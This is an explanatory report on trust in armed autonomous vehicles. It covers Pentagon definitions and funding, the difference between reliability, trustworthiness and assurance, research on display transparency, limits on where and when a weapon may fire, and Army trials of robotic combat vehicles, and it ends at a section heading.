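# Trust in autonomous weapons: design, reliability testing and field experience

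## Armed unmanned vehicles, the people who rely on them, and what trust means

An armed unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel that carries a weapon and no crew. A person may steer it from a distance, watch over it while software steers, or switch it on and leave the rest to the software. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator ("engage" is the military word for attack). The United States has flown armed, remotely controlled aircraft in combat since 2001, and it and other military powers now want machines that need less human attention. Jamming can cut the radio link that remote control depends on, and a soldier who has to steer every drone by hand cannot use many at once.

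The less attention people give an armed unmanned vehicle, the more they depend on it, and the more it matters whether their trust is well founded. Soldiers leave a good vehicle in the depot if they distrust it, and if they trust a bad one, they may discover the mistake only after it has fired on a bus. Some engineers and officials think designers can build well-founded trust into the machine. Others think it comes only from demonstrated reliability, meaning a record of the machine doing its job. The disagreement is hard to follow at first because people use "trust" to mean a feeling, a habit, a property of a machine or an official's signed approval.

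A large budget request and a new command have made the question of trust urgent. *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tries out drones and the software to coordinate them. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million of the year before. Most of the money may never arrive, because only $1 billion was in the ordinary budget and the other $53.6 billion depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for the group into its own bill, and Senate appropriators offered an additional $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced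 an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He said realistic exercises and, when possible, combat would be the test of which autonomous systems to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo under which the command is due to reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can begin its work, by 1 October 2027. Vincent adds that a new command of this kind needs a law from Congress.

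### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

A pilot and a sensor operator fly the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven American aircraft, over a satellite link from a ground station, often on another continent. They pick the target and release the weapon.

In supervised operation, software handles most tasks while a person assigns them, watches and can step in. The US Air Force is developing such a jet, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to carry missiles alongside crewed fighters. Software flies the jet, but under the Air Force's plans a person, perhaps the pilot of a nearby fighter, decides whether it may fire. The Pentagon asked for $2.58 billion for the aircraft in the 2027 budget, more than three times the request for the Reaper line, according to Congressional Research Service figures.

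The Israeli Harpy is a small autonomous aircraft with a built-in warhead. Soldiers launch it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor detects an enemy radar. It then dives onto the radar and explodes, without anyone approving that particular target.

These everyday labels are imprecise, and the Pentagon has defined its own weapons more strictly. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, pointed out that this is the 2012 wording without the word "human" before "operator". The directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, which limits the effect of the change.

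This definition classifies a weapon by who selects the target, regardless of who drives. A weapon can search for, track and rank targets, time the shot and home in, and still be semi-autonomous, as long as an operator has selected the individual target or specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. The Harpy is therefore autonomous, because its users choose an area and a class of transmitter rather than a particular radar. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft would be semi-autonomous if a person really does choose each target, however much of the flying its software does.

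The Pentagon counts an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as fully autonomous, although readers often place it between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Such a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, and its operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. A familiar example is the Phalanx gun on American warships, though these ships are crewed. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to halt it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches the semi-autonomous weapon to the phrase "in the loop" from the public debate, and the operator-supervised weapon to "on the loop". The difference for the operator is large, because a semi-autonomous weapon will not fire if the operator does nothing, while an operator-supervised one will.

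The policy may soon change. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators in 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected more frequent revisions after that, Military Times reported. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. In the targeting doctrine it revised in April, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the English version, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always remains in the loop for critical operational decisions.

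### A vehicle that guards a road

Suppose that an army parks an armed ground vehicle beside a road some way behind the front. It has tracks, a cannon, a daylight camera and a thermal camera. It must attack hostile armour that comes down the road and hold fire on everything else, including friendly tanks, ambulances, buses, tractors, people on foot and an enemy crew that has climbed out to surrender. Once a soldier has switched it to automatic mode, its software picks the targets, so it is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. A second soldier watches a screen a kilometre away and can stop it, so it is also operator-supervised. This vehicle is invented, but the example is a fair one. A photograph in Breaking Defense shows Project Origin, the US Army's stand-in for its planned Robotic Combat Vehicle, firing live ammunition in a 2021 exercise.

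The vehicle can let a hostile tank pass, or it can attack something it should have left alone, which is a wrongful engagement. Engineers can nearly always reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other, since they can change how strong the evidence must be before the software fires. A vehicle that never fired would make no wrongful engagements, but it would be useless. The Pentagon's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as "never engaging targets". Its definition of failure covers jamming, decoys, human error and unforeseen situations, as well as broken parts and bad code.

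Several people have to depend on this vehicle, and they do not face the same decision.

The operator decides, minute by minute, whether to leave the vehicle in automatic mode, check what it is tracking, override it or switch it off. The infantry dug in near the road cannot monitor or control the vehicle, but they have to decide whether to walk across its field of fire at night. Their commander decides whether to put the vehicle on this road, under what limits, and how many soldiers to send elsewhere because it covers the gap. If the vehicle then fails to stop a tank, the people harmed may be several kilometres away.

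A new autonomous weapon of this kind would need the approval of three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before soldiers receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times; the under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. These officials, who will not be on the road with the weapon, decide whether the army may have it and for what uses. The public, through Congress, decides whether to pay for such weapons and whether to tolerate them.

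Evidence that convinces one of these people may not convince another. Tate (2021) gives an example from civil aviation in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that works for the Pentagon. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it told the public that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. That might well have reassured a nervous passenger, but no regulator could have used it as evidence.

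### Trust, reliance, reliability

Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a machine when its failure could do harm. This definition owes much to John Lee and Katrina See, whose 2004 article on trust in automation became a standard reference for people who study operators and machines. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their view of trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. An operator doesn't need trust if they can see exactly what the vehicle will do or if they lose nothing when it fails.

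Reliance is what a person does with the machine, including whether they use it, check it, override it or switch it off. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A private under orders may rely on a vehicle that frightens him, and an operator who trusts the vehicle may still confirm every target because the procedure requires it. Beltrão and colleagues, who work on questionnaires that measure people's general readiness to trust a technology, acknowledge that it is uncertain how far this readiness affects behaviour. A survey in which soldiers say they trust a machine is therefore weak evidence that they will use it, and even weaker evidence that they should use it.

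Reliability is a property of the machine, the probability that it does its task correctly under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. Suppose the road vehicle treats each passing vehicle correctly with probability 0.999, and its errors are independent of one another. On a road with 200 vehicles a day, the chance of a day without an error is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 0.82. The vehicle will make at least one mistake on roughly one day in five or six, and about six mistakes in a month. On a track with two vehicles a day, the same machine would go more than a year, on average, between mistakes. It is "99.9 per cent reliable" in both places, so a commander can learn very little from that figure without knowing the conditions and the number of uses.

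### Trustworthiness and assurance

A machine needs more than reliability to be worth trusting. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well, and it dependably avoids doing undesirable things. The people meant to work with it also dependably use it correctly.

For the road vehicle, the first condition covers the hostile tanks and the second covers the buses. Engineers are most tempted to leave the condition about people to somebody else, and Tate gives two civilian examples of what happens when it fails. One is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. Even if each component works as specified, the car is not trustworthy, because people are very bad at watching a task in which they have no part. The other is software for reading medical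 images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinical practice, it raised costs without finding more cancers, and in some cases patients did worse. One possible explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A stop button that relies on a soldier who has watched an empty road for nine hours has the same weakness as the car that relies on a bored driver.

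Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness. People who trust a machine too much use it where they should not, and people who trust it too little leave a good machine idle. Beltrão and colleagues use the established terms for these errors, misuse and disuse. They treat even the top answer on their own scale, "I trust it completely", as a possible warning sign, though this is an assumption of their method and not something they set out to prove. Calibration also has to be specific to the conditions. An operator may be right to depend on the road vehicle at noon and wrong to do so in fog, so a single level of trust in the vehicle will be mistaken in one case or the other.

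The officials who approve a weapon need what Tate calls assurance. A system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. How much confidence is enough depends on whose trust is at issue, how much the risks and benefits call for, and how much the evidence can support. Assurance is usually set out in an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Safety engineers and cybersecurity specialists have written such cases for years, and international standards bodies have adopted the method. A case for the road vehicle might include the claim that it attacks fewer than one in so many thousand civilian vehicles on open roads in daylight. It would then describe the trials behind the number and give the reasons for thinking that the test road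 resembles the real one. An officer who lets the vehicle fire on a range with nobody near it needs a much shorter case than an official who sends it to war.

### Four cases

The road vehicle can show how these things come apart.

Suppose testers have counted very few errors in thousands of encounters with an armed unmanned vehicle. During training, however, its turret once swung towards a friendly truck. It did not fire, and it would not have fired, but the story spread through the battalion and every operator now keeps the vehicle in manual mode. Improving the gun or the cameras would not change this, because the problem is that operators trust the vehicle far less than its reliability justifies.

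Suppose the software confuses buses with armoured personnel carriers in fog, but the first two months on the road are clear and dry. Nothing goes wrong, so the operators stop checking, the infantry walk freely across the field of fire, and the commander moves a platoon elsewhere. They all use the vehicle and would sincerely say they trust it. Their confidence is based on real experience, but none of that experience was in fog.

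A different commander takes a vehicle with a good record on an open road and sends it to a checkpoint in a town, where traffic is dense, cars stop at odd angles, and militia fighters drive the same kind of pickup trucks as farmers. The vehicle has not changed, but its reliability was measured on a different task under different conditions, so its reliability at the checkpoint is, strictly speaking, unknown.

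The remaining case, a system that is trustworthy but has no assurance, troubles Tate most. He compares systems based on machine learning to early bridges, which engineers could often put up more easily than they could work out what load the bridges would bear. If testers ran 50 encounters with a road vehicle that would attack one civilian vehicle in 100,000, it would almost certainly make no mistake. But a vehicle that would attack one in 100 would also get through 50 encounters without a mistake about six times in ten (0.99 to the power of 50 is about 0.61). A careful official who saw two clean records could not tell which vehicle was which, and would have to keep even the better one off the road.

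### Two answers

Gary Palmer, Anne Selwyn and Dan Zwillinger, in a 2016 chapter on what they named the "Trust V", wrote that trust, "like quality, must be built into the system", and proposed methods for every phase of a project from the first concept onwards. In 2021, Margarita Konaev, Tina Huang and Husanjot Chahal of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the same aim in terms of features that make a system more transparent, explainable, auditable, reliable, robust and responsive.

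The strongest case for building trust in through design begins with the limits of testing, which can find faults but cannot give a machine good properties it lacks. A test record also describes the past, while the operator has to judge the shape on the screen now. Only the design can help with that, for example through a display that shows how the software has classified the shape and with what confidence. Design can also make some errors impossible. If a steel stop prevents the gun from turning towards friendly lines, nobody needs ten thousand trials to believe that it will not fire in that direction. And the first users of a machine have no record of its use to rely on, so they need other grounds for trust. Even Tate, who rejects the idea that anyone can build trust in, accepts that design determines how people and machine work together, and that later training or a new screen layout generally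 cannot repair this.

The rival answer is that trust in a system should come from its record. Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and her co-authors Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz argued in their 2020 paper, *Building Trust through Testing*, that the ultimate goal of testing is to build trust with the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to give it a task. They said testing should do this by giving both relevant data they can easily understand.

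The best argument on this side is that only counting what happens can show whether a design feature works. A display can be clear and fluent but still wrong. When software has learned its behaviour from examples, even its makers cannot tell from the code what it will do with a new image, so they have to inspect its behaviour. People who cannot judge the design can also understand a record. The infantryman by the road, the senator and the sceptical ally all know what "two wrongful engagements in forty thousand encounters" means, and they can rely on it much as passengers board an airliner without any view about its flight software. On this account, a feature that raises trust without improving performance does harm, because it moves people closer to the position of the battalion that had not yet met fog. If performance is good and people can see that it is, trust will develop over time without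 anyone having to engineer it.

Commanders who base trust on design would give different orders for the same vehicle than those who base it on the record. If the vehicle had steel stops, a display that soldiers could understand in an afternoon, and only forty test encounters, those who trust design would put it on the road within tight limits. Those who trust the record would have a soldier approve every shot until it had completed many more encounters. If it instead had forty thousand clean encounters and software that its own makers could not explain, those who trust the record would put it on the road, and those who trust design would have a soldier approve every shot.

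## Whether trust can be built in by design

A commander who puts the road vehicle into service after forty test encounters because it has steel stops and a clear display is assuming two things. The first is that people are more willing to depend on a machine with certain features, such as transparency (a display of what the machine is doing and why), explanations of its choices, a stated level of confidence, a well-arranged screen and an operator override. The second is that the extra trust is warranted. If both are true, designers can deliberately produce warranted trust before the machine has much of a record.

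In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) surveyed the research behind this argument and found that American defence researchers had mostly tried to engineer trust into systems and had seldom studied trust itself. One of their examples is a supply convoy in which some trucks have no driver. A soldier driving another truck needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. Those who think trust can be built in would therefore have designers require from the start that the soldier can ask the system a what-if question and get an answer in his own terms. Engineers would then build that feature and testers would certify it. Konaev and her colleagues find it hard to imagine winning operators' trust without such work, but they call it "necessary, but not sufficient", because trust also varies with a person's age, culture, training and stress.

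Others make the claim with fewer reservations. Colin Parris, then chief technology officer of GE Digital, wrote in 2019 that the promise of autonomous systems in industry counts for nothing "unless you have built-in trust". In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies bearing on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) recommend that such weapons give understandable explanations of their decisions, which they say increases users' trust.

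### The Army's robot and its mistakes

Much of the military research on transparency uses a model that Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It sorts what a machine can show its operator into three levels: what it is doing and trying to achieve, why, and what the operator should expect to happen. At level one, the road vehicle's screen might outline a shape and show that the gun is tracking it. At level two, it might list the features that match a tank, and at level three, predict where the shape will be in ten seconds and what lies behind it.

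The laboratory tried the model on the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that accompanies an infantry squad, in a series of simulations. In one, reported in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, participants trusted the robot more and kept better track of events when its display showed predicted outcomes as well as planned actions and reasons. Konaev and colleagues report that information about the robot's uncertainty did not increase trust further in this project, although other researchers have found that people consider a machine more trustworthy when it displays its uncertainty.

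So far this supports the first premise. But nearly all the machines in such experiments worked perfectly, and the interesting case is a machine that makes mistakes.

In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) varied whether a robot made errors and how much of its reasoning it displayed, which gave four combinations. Participants watched a simulated squad and its robot cross a training course while looking out for targets in the surroundings. The simulated soldiers always responded correctly to what they met, but in the conditions with errors the robot sometimes responded wrongly.

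The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that people rated a robot's reliability lower after seeing it make an error, and that these ratings recovered slowly even when it made no more errors. People's confidence in their own ratings stayed low for the rest of the trials. They also trusted the robot less and thought it less intelligent, likable and safe. Seeing more of the robot's reasoning did not prevent these effects, and it raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Neither the errors nor the extra reasoning changed how many targets people spotted, how hard they felt they were working, or their situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on around them).

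This experiment is good evidence for a narrower claim than the one people often cite it to prove, which is that reliability matters more than transparency. In every trial the robot displayed its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome. The more transparent version added the underlying logic, so the experiment compared two levels of explanation and never tested a robot that explained nothing. The participants were observers who could not override the robot and lost nothing when it failed, so they were giving opinions about a machine they did not depend on. The laboratory's account reports the direction of the effects but not their size. It also compares people who saw an error with people who never did, which is a little puzzling because in the paper's design each participant saw every combination. Presumably the comparison is with people who had not yet seen the faulty robot.

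The effect of transparency seems to depend a good deal on what people do with the machine. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military, selected from 1,714 articles. Transparency looked promising where people judged a machine's proposals or supervised it and stepped in when needed. In several of these experiments, they accepted more of the good proposals and rejected more of the bad ones, usually without a heavier mental load. Where people only watched, as they did with the Army's robot, the results were mixed. The pattern is tentative because 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

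If the finding does hold, transparency would help least where the machine has the most autonomy, which is a problem for the argument that trust can be built in by design. An operator who approves every shot the road vehicle takes is judging proposals, so a good display should help. An operator who has watched an empty road for nine hours while the vehicle picks its own targets is much more like the people who only watched.

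*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) still describes reliability as the dominant influence on trust, based on earlier experiments. In one of them, from 2013, operators adjusted their trust within about 20 interactions to match the reliability they observed, though their accuracy depended on how clear the feedback was. In another, from 2015, inconsistent behaviour damaged trust more than occasional failures did. Designers can address both findings by making feedback clear and behaviour predictable. The evidence therefore supports a weak form of the first premise, that design features can raise trust in some tasks, though a visible mistake can undo much of the gain.

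### Trust that the machine has not earned

The second premise is weaker, because a display cannot guarantee that the machine behind it is good. Chen's *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) summarised the research on her own model favourably. As transparency increased, operators performed better and matched their trust more closely to the machine's reliability, without reporting significantly more work. She also warned, citing a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, that showing people predicted outcomes may lead them to trust an unreliable machine too much. Trust in the Army's robot was highest when predicted outcomes were added to its display. If a weapon mistook a bus on the road for a tank, its display would still show a shell striking a tank with nobody behind it.

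Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed an experiment in which licensed operators worked in a simulated nuclear control room while software started up the whole plant. When the operators had dedicated displays of the software's activities, they noticed fewer deviations in the process and checked less of the system's information for themselves.

Humanlike features can affect trust without giving any information about performance. Konaev and colleagues report that a robot's posture, head movements and eye movements affect how far people trust it. The warmth people perceive in a robot also affects trust, independently of how well it works. Few weapons in service have such features, but a voice in the operator's headset would be easy to add, and it would sound just as calm if the system mistook a bus for a target.

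Removing the explanations does not solve the problem. Other work that Konaev and colleagues cite found that the harder it is for operators to work out the factors behind a machine's decision, the more readily they accept it without question. This tendency may also vary by culture. In a comparison Chen describes of participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, the Taiwanese were more inclined to accept a machine's recommendations when these came without an explanation. An army that buys an ally's weapon may therefore need a different screen and different training than the ally uses.

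The best evidence on the designers' side comes from Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*. Thirty-two people worked with a simulated swarm of drones under different levels of reliability and transparency. People who trusted the swarm more tended to rely on it more and respond faster, whether their trust came from its reliability or its transparency. But they rightly rejected what the swarm offered less often when their trust came from reliability, and more often when it came from transparency. This is plausibly because someone who knows a machine is usually right stops checking it, while someone who can see its reasons has a chance of noticing bad ones. Hussein and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary wherever people have to take part in the decision, especially when the swarm is very reliable.

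These are correlations among 32 people, but they count against the view that a good record is enough, because such a record can produce the kind of trust that lets a rare error through. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the extreme case. Trust also did not rise steadily with reliability in a 2017 experiment that *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* describes. It jumped when reliability reached roughly 70 to 80 per cent, which suggests that further improvement adds less and less trust. A system that judged 200 passing vehicles a day would get 40 wrong each day at 80 per cent reliability, two a day at 99 per cent, and one every fifty days at 99.99 per cent. An operator may trust the last two almost equally, although the difference between them is most of what matters in a weapon.

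A small civilian trial from September 2026 suggests that correcting a system's answers may help bring users' trust into line with its trustworthiness. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that continually estimated the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and reacted when the two diverged. They ran it through 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law. They had planned to respond to excessive trust with explanations, but the logs showed that corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases they observed. Unlike a supplementary explanation, a correction changes the answer itself. This is a hint at most, because six cases are very few and the estimate of trustworthiness relied on an observer's judgement.

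### Tate's objection, and a reply

Tate thinks trying to build in trust by design is a mistake. The operator, the commander, Congress and the public each need something different, he argues, so there is no single kind of trust for a feature to produce. He also complains that proponents assume the right kind of transparency will lead to the right kind of trust but never explain how. The word "transparency" encourages this assumption because it suggests a window through which everyone sees the same thing. The explanation that best helps an operator rely on a machine appropriately is generally not the one that best assures a regulator or wins the public's trust.

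According to Tate, designers have no method for building trust into a machine in advance, the way a tailor can build durability into a coat or a watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch. He says they would need a good deal of trial and error with the people involved to find out how the machine should be used and which forms of transparency help whom, and they cannot do this "by themselves in their workshop".

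Tate raises the same objection to testing. Flournoy and her co-authors ask testing to build the trust of both commander and operator, and Tate replies that this treats two different needs as one. The commander needs assurance, which test data can support if somebody sets the data out as an argument. The operator needs to rely on the machine when it is right and override it when it is wrong, and that also depends on the screen, training and time spent with the machine. Tate therefore rejects both of the usual answers, that trust can be engineered directly and that it follows automatically from demonstrated reliability. Each kind of trust takes further deliberate action, such as an assurance case written for a particular official or a course of practice for a particular crew.

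The Army's experiment supports him on both points. The robot's explanations did not preserve people's trust after an error, and its faultless performance afterwards did not fully restore it.

The disagreement is partly about what the word "design" covers. Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger, whose "Trust V" Tate criticizes, say that customers, users and contractors must negotiate which methods to use. An engineer could fairly answer that good design consists of trial and error with users. Tate allows that explanations are useful when they improve the operator's reliance or strengthen a claim in an assurance case. Experimenters can measure whether they do, and the drone-swarm experiment suggests that they sometimes do. Tate is still right that none of this lets a designer promise trust in advance.

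Designers do better to reduce the amount of trust a weapon needs than to promise to build trust in. People need trust only where a failure could do harm, so ruling out some of the harm reduces the trust needed. This suggests separating features that change how people see a machine from features that change what it can do. A rough test is whether the feature would prevent any wrongful engagements if nobody looked at the screen. A lock that disables the gun outside a certain area would prevent some, while a colour-coded confidence bar would prevent none.

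### Limits on what the machine can do

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already asks for limits of this kind. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period and the area that its commander and operator intend, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The road vehicle can show what such limits involve. (The numbers that follow are illustrations.)

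The simplest geographic limit is a steel stop, which needs no software. It restricts the gun's angle relative to the hull, so the blocked directions change whenever the vehicle turns. If the driver parks a quarter-turn out of place, the stop blocks the wrong directions and leaves the gun free to point at friendly infantry. A software limit avoids this by using map positions. The vehicle gets its own position from a navigation receiver and its heading from a compass or gyroscope, then measures the target's bearing and distance to calculate its location. It fires only if that location is inside an area the commander has drawn on the map.

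Such a limit can prevent attacks on anything outside the area, however badly the software has classified it, but it does not protect a bus inside the area. It also depends on accurate measurements. An error of one degree in heading shifts the calculated position of a target two kilometres away by about 35 metres, so the boundary needs a margin. Testers have to find out how large the errors become after a day of driving and firing, and what happens when the enemy jams the receiver or feeds it a false position. A shell that misses keeps going, so the area in which the vehicle may choose targets has to be smaller than the area that is clear of friendly troops.

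A **time limit** makes the permission to fire expire. If a commander knows that the road is closed to civilians from two until four in the morning, the permission can end at four, and the vehicle then holds fire until somebody renews it. This prevents attacks based on outdated information and reduces the number of chances to make a mistake. For a 99.9 per cent reliable vehicle on the busy road, with traffic spread evenly, the chance of at least one error falls from about 18 per cent over a full day to under 2 per cent over two hours. The software is still just as likely to misjudge each vehicle it assesses. Testers need to check that the permission does not return when the computer restarts, and that the vehicle behaves sensibly if the time runs out while it is tracking something.

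An abort control works only if the operator notices the problem, decides to act and presses the button early enough for the signal to reach the weapon and stop it. If the screen shows the vehicle's chosen target four seconds before it fires, an operator who takes three seconds to notice a problem and two to decide will press the button only after the shot. Some missiles can still turn away after launch, but a cannon shell cannot. Testers therefore have to time the whole sequence with ordinary soldiers who are tired and busy, because a bench test of the button would miss the operator's reaction, which is the slowest part.

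Designers also have to choose what the vehicle does when it loses radio contact. If it fires unless it receives a stop signal, an enemy who jams the radio can prevent the operator from stopping an attack. If it fires only while it receives a permission signal, an enemy can use jamming to keep it from firing. The second design is safer for civilians but worse for the troops the vehicle is supposed to protect. Engineering can't eliminate this choice, and the commander should know which option the designers chose.

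**Refusal when uncertain.** The software scores how likely each vehicle is to be hostile and fires only when the score is above a high threshold. When the score is uncertain, it holds fire or asks the operator. This can prevent wrongful engagements when the software has some sign that it may be wrong. However, holding fire lets some tanks through, and asking takes up the operator's attention. If the software refers one vehicle in ten, the operator gets 20 questions a day on this road, which is manageable, but a crew supervising thirty such weapons would get 600.

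This safeguard depends on the score being right. If the software gives high scores to buses in fog, they pass the threshold and the gun does not refuse to attack. A score can also mislead when the software recognises vehicles as well as it did in testing. Suppose that half the vehicles on the test range were tanks, and that 99 of every 100 vehicles scoring 0.99 there were tanks. Such a score favours a tank by 99 to 1. If only one vehicle in 200 on the real road is an enemy tank, the odds before scoring are 1 to 199. Multiplying the two gives odds of 99 to 199, or about one chance in three, so about two of every three vehicles that the gun attacked at that score would not be enemy tanks. Engineers can correct for this if they know the mix of traffic, so testers have to check the scores against traffic like that on the road where the vehicle will serve.

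Cools and Maathuis report that attempts to turn rules of engagement and the law of war into software that would block anything unlawful have mostly failed. They also report that nobody has a practical method for reproducing the judgement of whether an attack is proportionate. A boundary on a map is much easier to program, which is a large part of its appeal.

Testing each limit separately would not rule out both failing together. Cools and Maathuis warn that even a strong reliability programme cannot fully assure an autonomous weapon, because its subsystems interact in ways nobody predicted. On the road vehicle, the area limit depends on the vehicle's position and the time limit depends on the hour, and a designer might well take both from the same satellite receiver. An enemy who sent that receiver false signals could defeat both limits at once.

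## How soldiers and pilots come to trust machines in trials

Limits on where and when a weapon can fire reduce how much people need to trust it, but someone still has to decide whether to switch it on and how closely to watch it. People who think trust comes from a machine's record predict that soldiers who see an armed machine perform well will come to depend on it. Researchers for the US Army and Air Force have studied this with real and simulated weapons. They have found some support for the prediction, but it is hard to test because trust is difficult to measure and the machines keep breaking.

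Soldiers tend to start out sceptical of autonomous weapons. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* describes a survey of 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, published in about 2020. A significant majority were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. The benefits they found most persuasive were safety, accuracy, reliability and less harm to civilians and their own side, well ahead of saving money. Most had presumably never used such a weapon, so their answers were not based on experience, but they suggest that good performance is the right way to win over sceptics.

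### High scores and low trust at Fort Carson

In 2020 a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested how the US Army hoped to use armed ground vehicles. Soldiers controlled robotic combat vehicles from inside a modified armoured vehicle. Each robotic vehicle had an operator and a gunner. After practising in simulators and then on the vehicles, four crews fired live ammunition on a gunnery course. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, reported the crews' scores and their opinions of the machines.

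The four crews could earn up to 100 points in each of seven engagements and needed 70 to qualify. They qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Two crews qualified every time and a third missed once, with totals of 689, 685 and 600 out of 700. (The paper prints the best total as 684, but the seven scores add up to 689.) The fourth crew, the least experienced, totalled 299 because it was slow to identify targets and fire at them.

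The soldiers' trust was much lower than these scores would suggest. They filled in one questionnaire about the cameras and other systems that showed them their surroundings, and another about the gunnery. The crews of the robotic vehicles also rated the vehicles themselves. The average answers were:

| Soldier's job | Trust in cameras and similar systems (0 to 100) | Robotic vehicle is trustworthy (1 to 7) | Gunnery questionnaire (1 to 5) |
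|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of robotic vehicle | 25.9 | 1.57 | 2.97 |
| Gunner of robotic vehicle | 50.6 | 3.50 | 3.34 |
| Operator in control vehicle | 52.3 | – | 2.15 |
| Gunner in control vehicle | 42.9 | – | 2.66 |

Operators and gunners both rated the robotic vehicle below the neutral score of 4 on intelligence, safety, trustworthiness and autonomous capability. They also did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, despite substantial training.

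The soldiers' trust was low despite good scores, but the scores measured the crews at least as much as the machines. People had to find the targets and did much of the work manually, so a score of 100 was better evidence that a gunner could hit targets with a remote weapon than that the software worked well. The soldiers had seen for themselves that displays had technical faults, that the vehicle could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode, and that the cause of a failure was not always clear. Their low trust was therefore probably about right, and it may even have followed performance closely if they were judging the machine rather than the team.

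Gunners rated the vehicle's autonomous capability only 2.00 out of 7 and regarded its autonomous driving as a problem, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, a commander who gives one soldier a good or bad experience with a machine also affects the trust of the people that soldier talks to.

The experiment involved twelve soldiers and used vehicles at an early stage of development. Opinions differed widely, and the standard deviation of the operators' trust in the cameras was 32.6, larger than the average. The averages also cannot show whether trust would have grown as the engineers fixed the faults.

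*Team and Individual Trust Progression for Human-Autonomy Teaming* describes an experiment in which 22 teams recruited at a university carried out a mission with simulated robotic combat vehicles in the video game *Minecraft*. Their trust in the vehicles was significantly lower in phases when breakdowns held up the mission, and it recovered in later phases without breakdowns. Observers of the Army's small squad robot had regained confidence more slowly after an error. Experienced pilots also seem able to limit their distrust to the machine that fails. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports a simulator experiment in which 13 fighter pilots worked with several drones, and one unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable ones. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

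People's stated trust roughly follows what they see a machine do, at least when they can see it clearly. How useful this is to a commander depends on whether stated trust is what he needs to know.

### Asking soldiers

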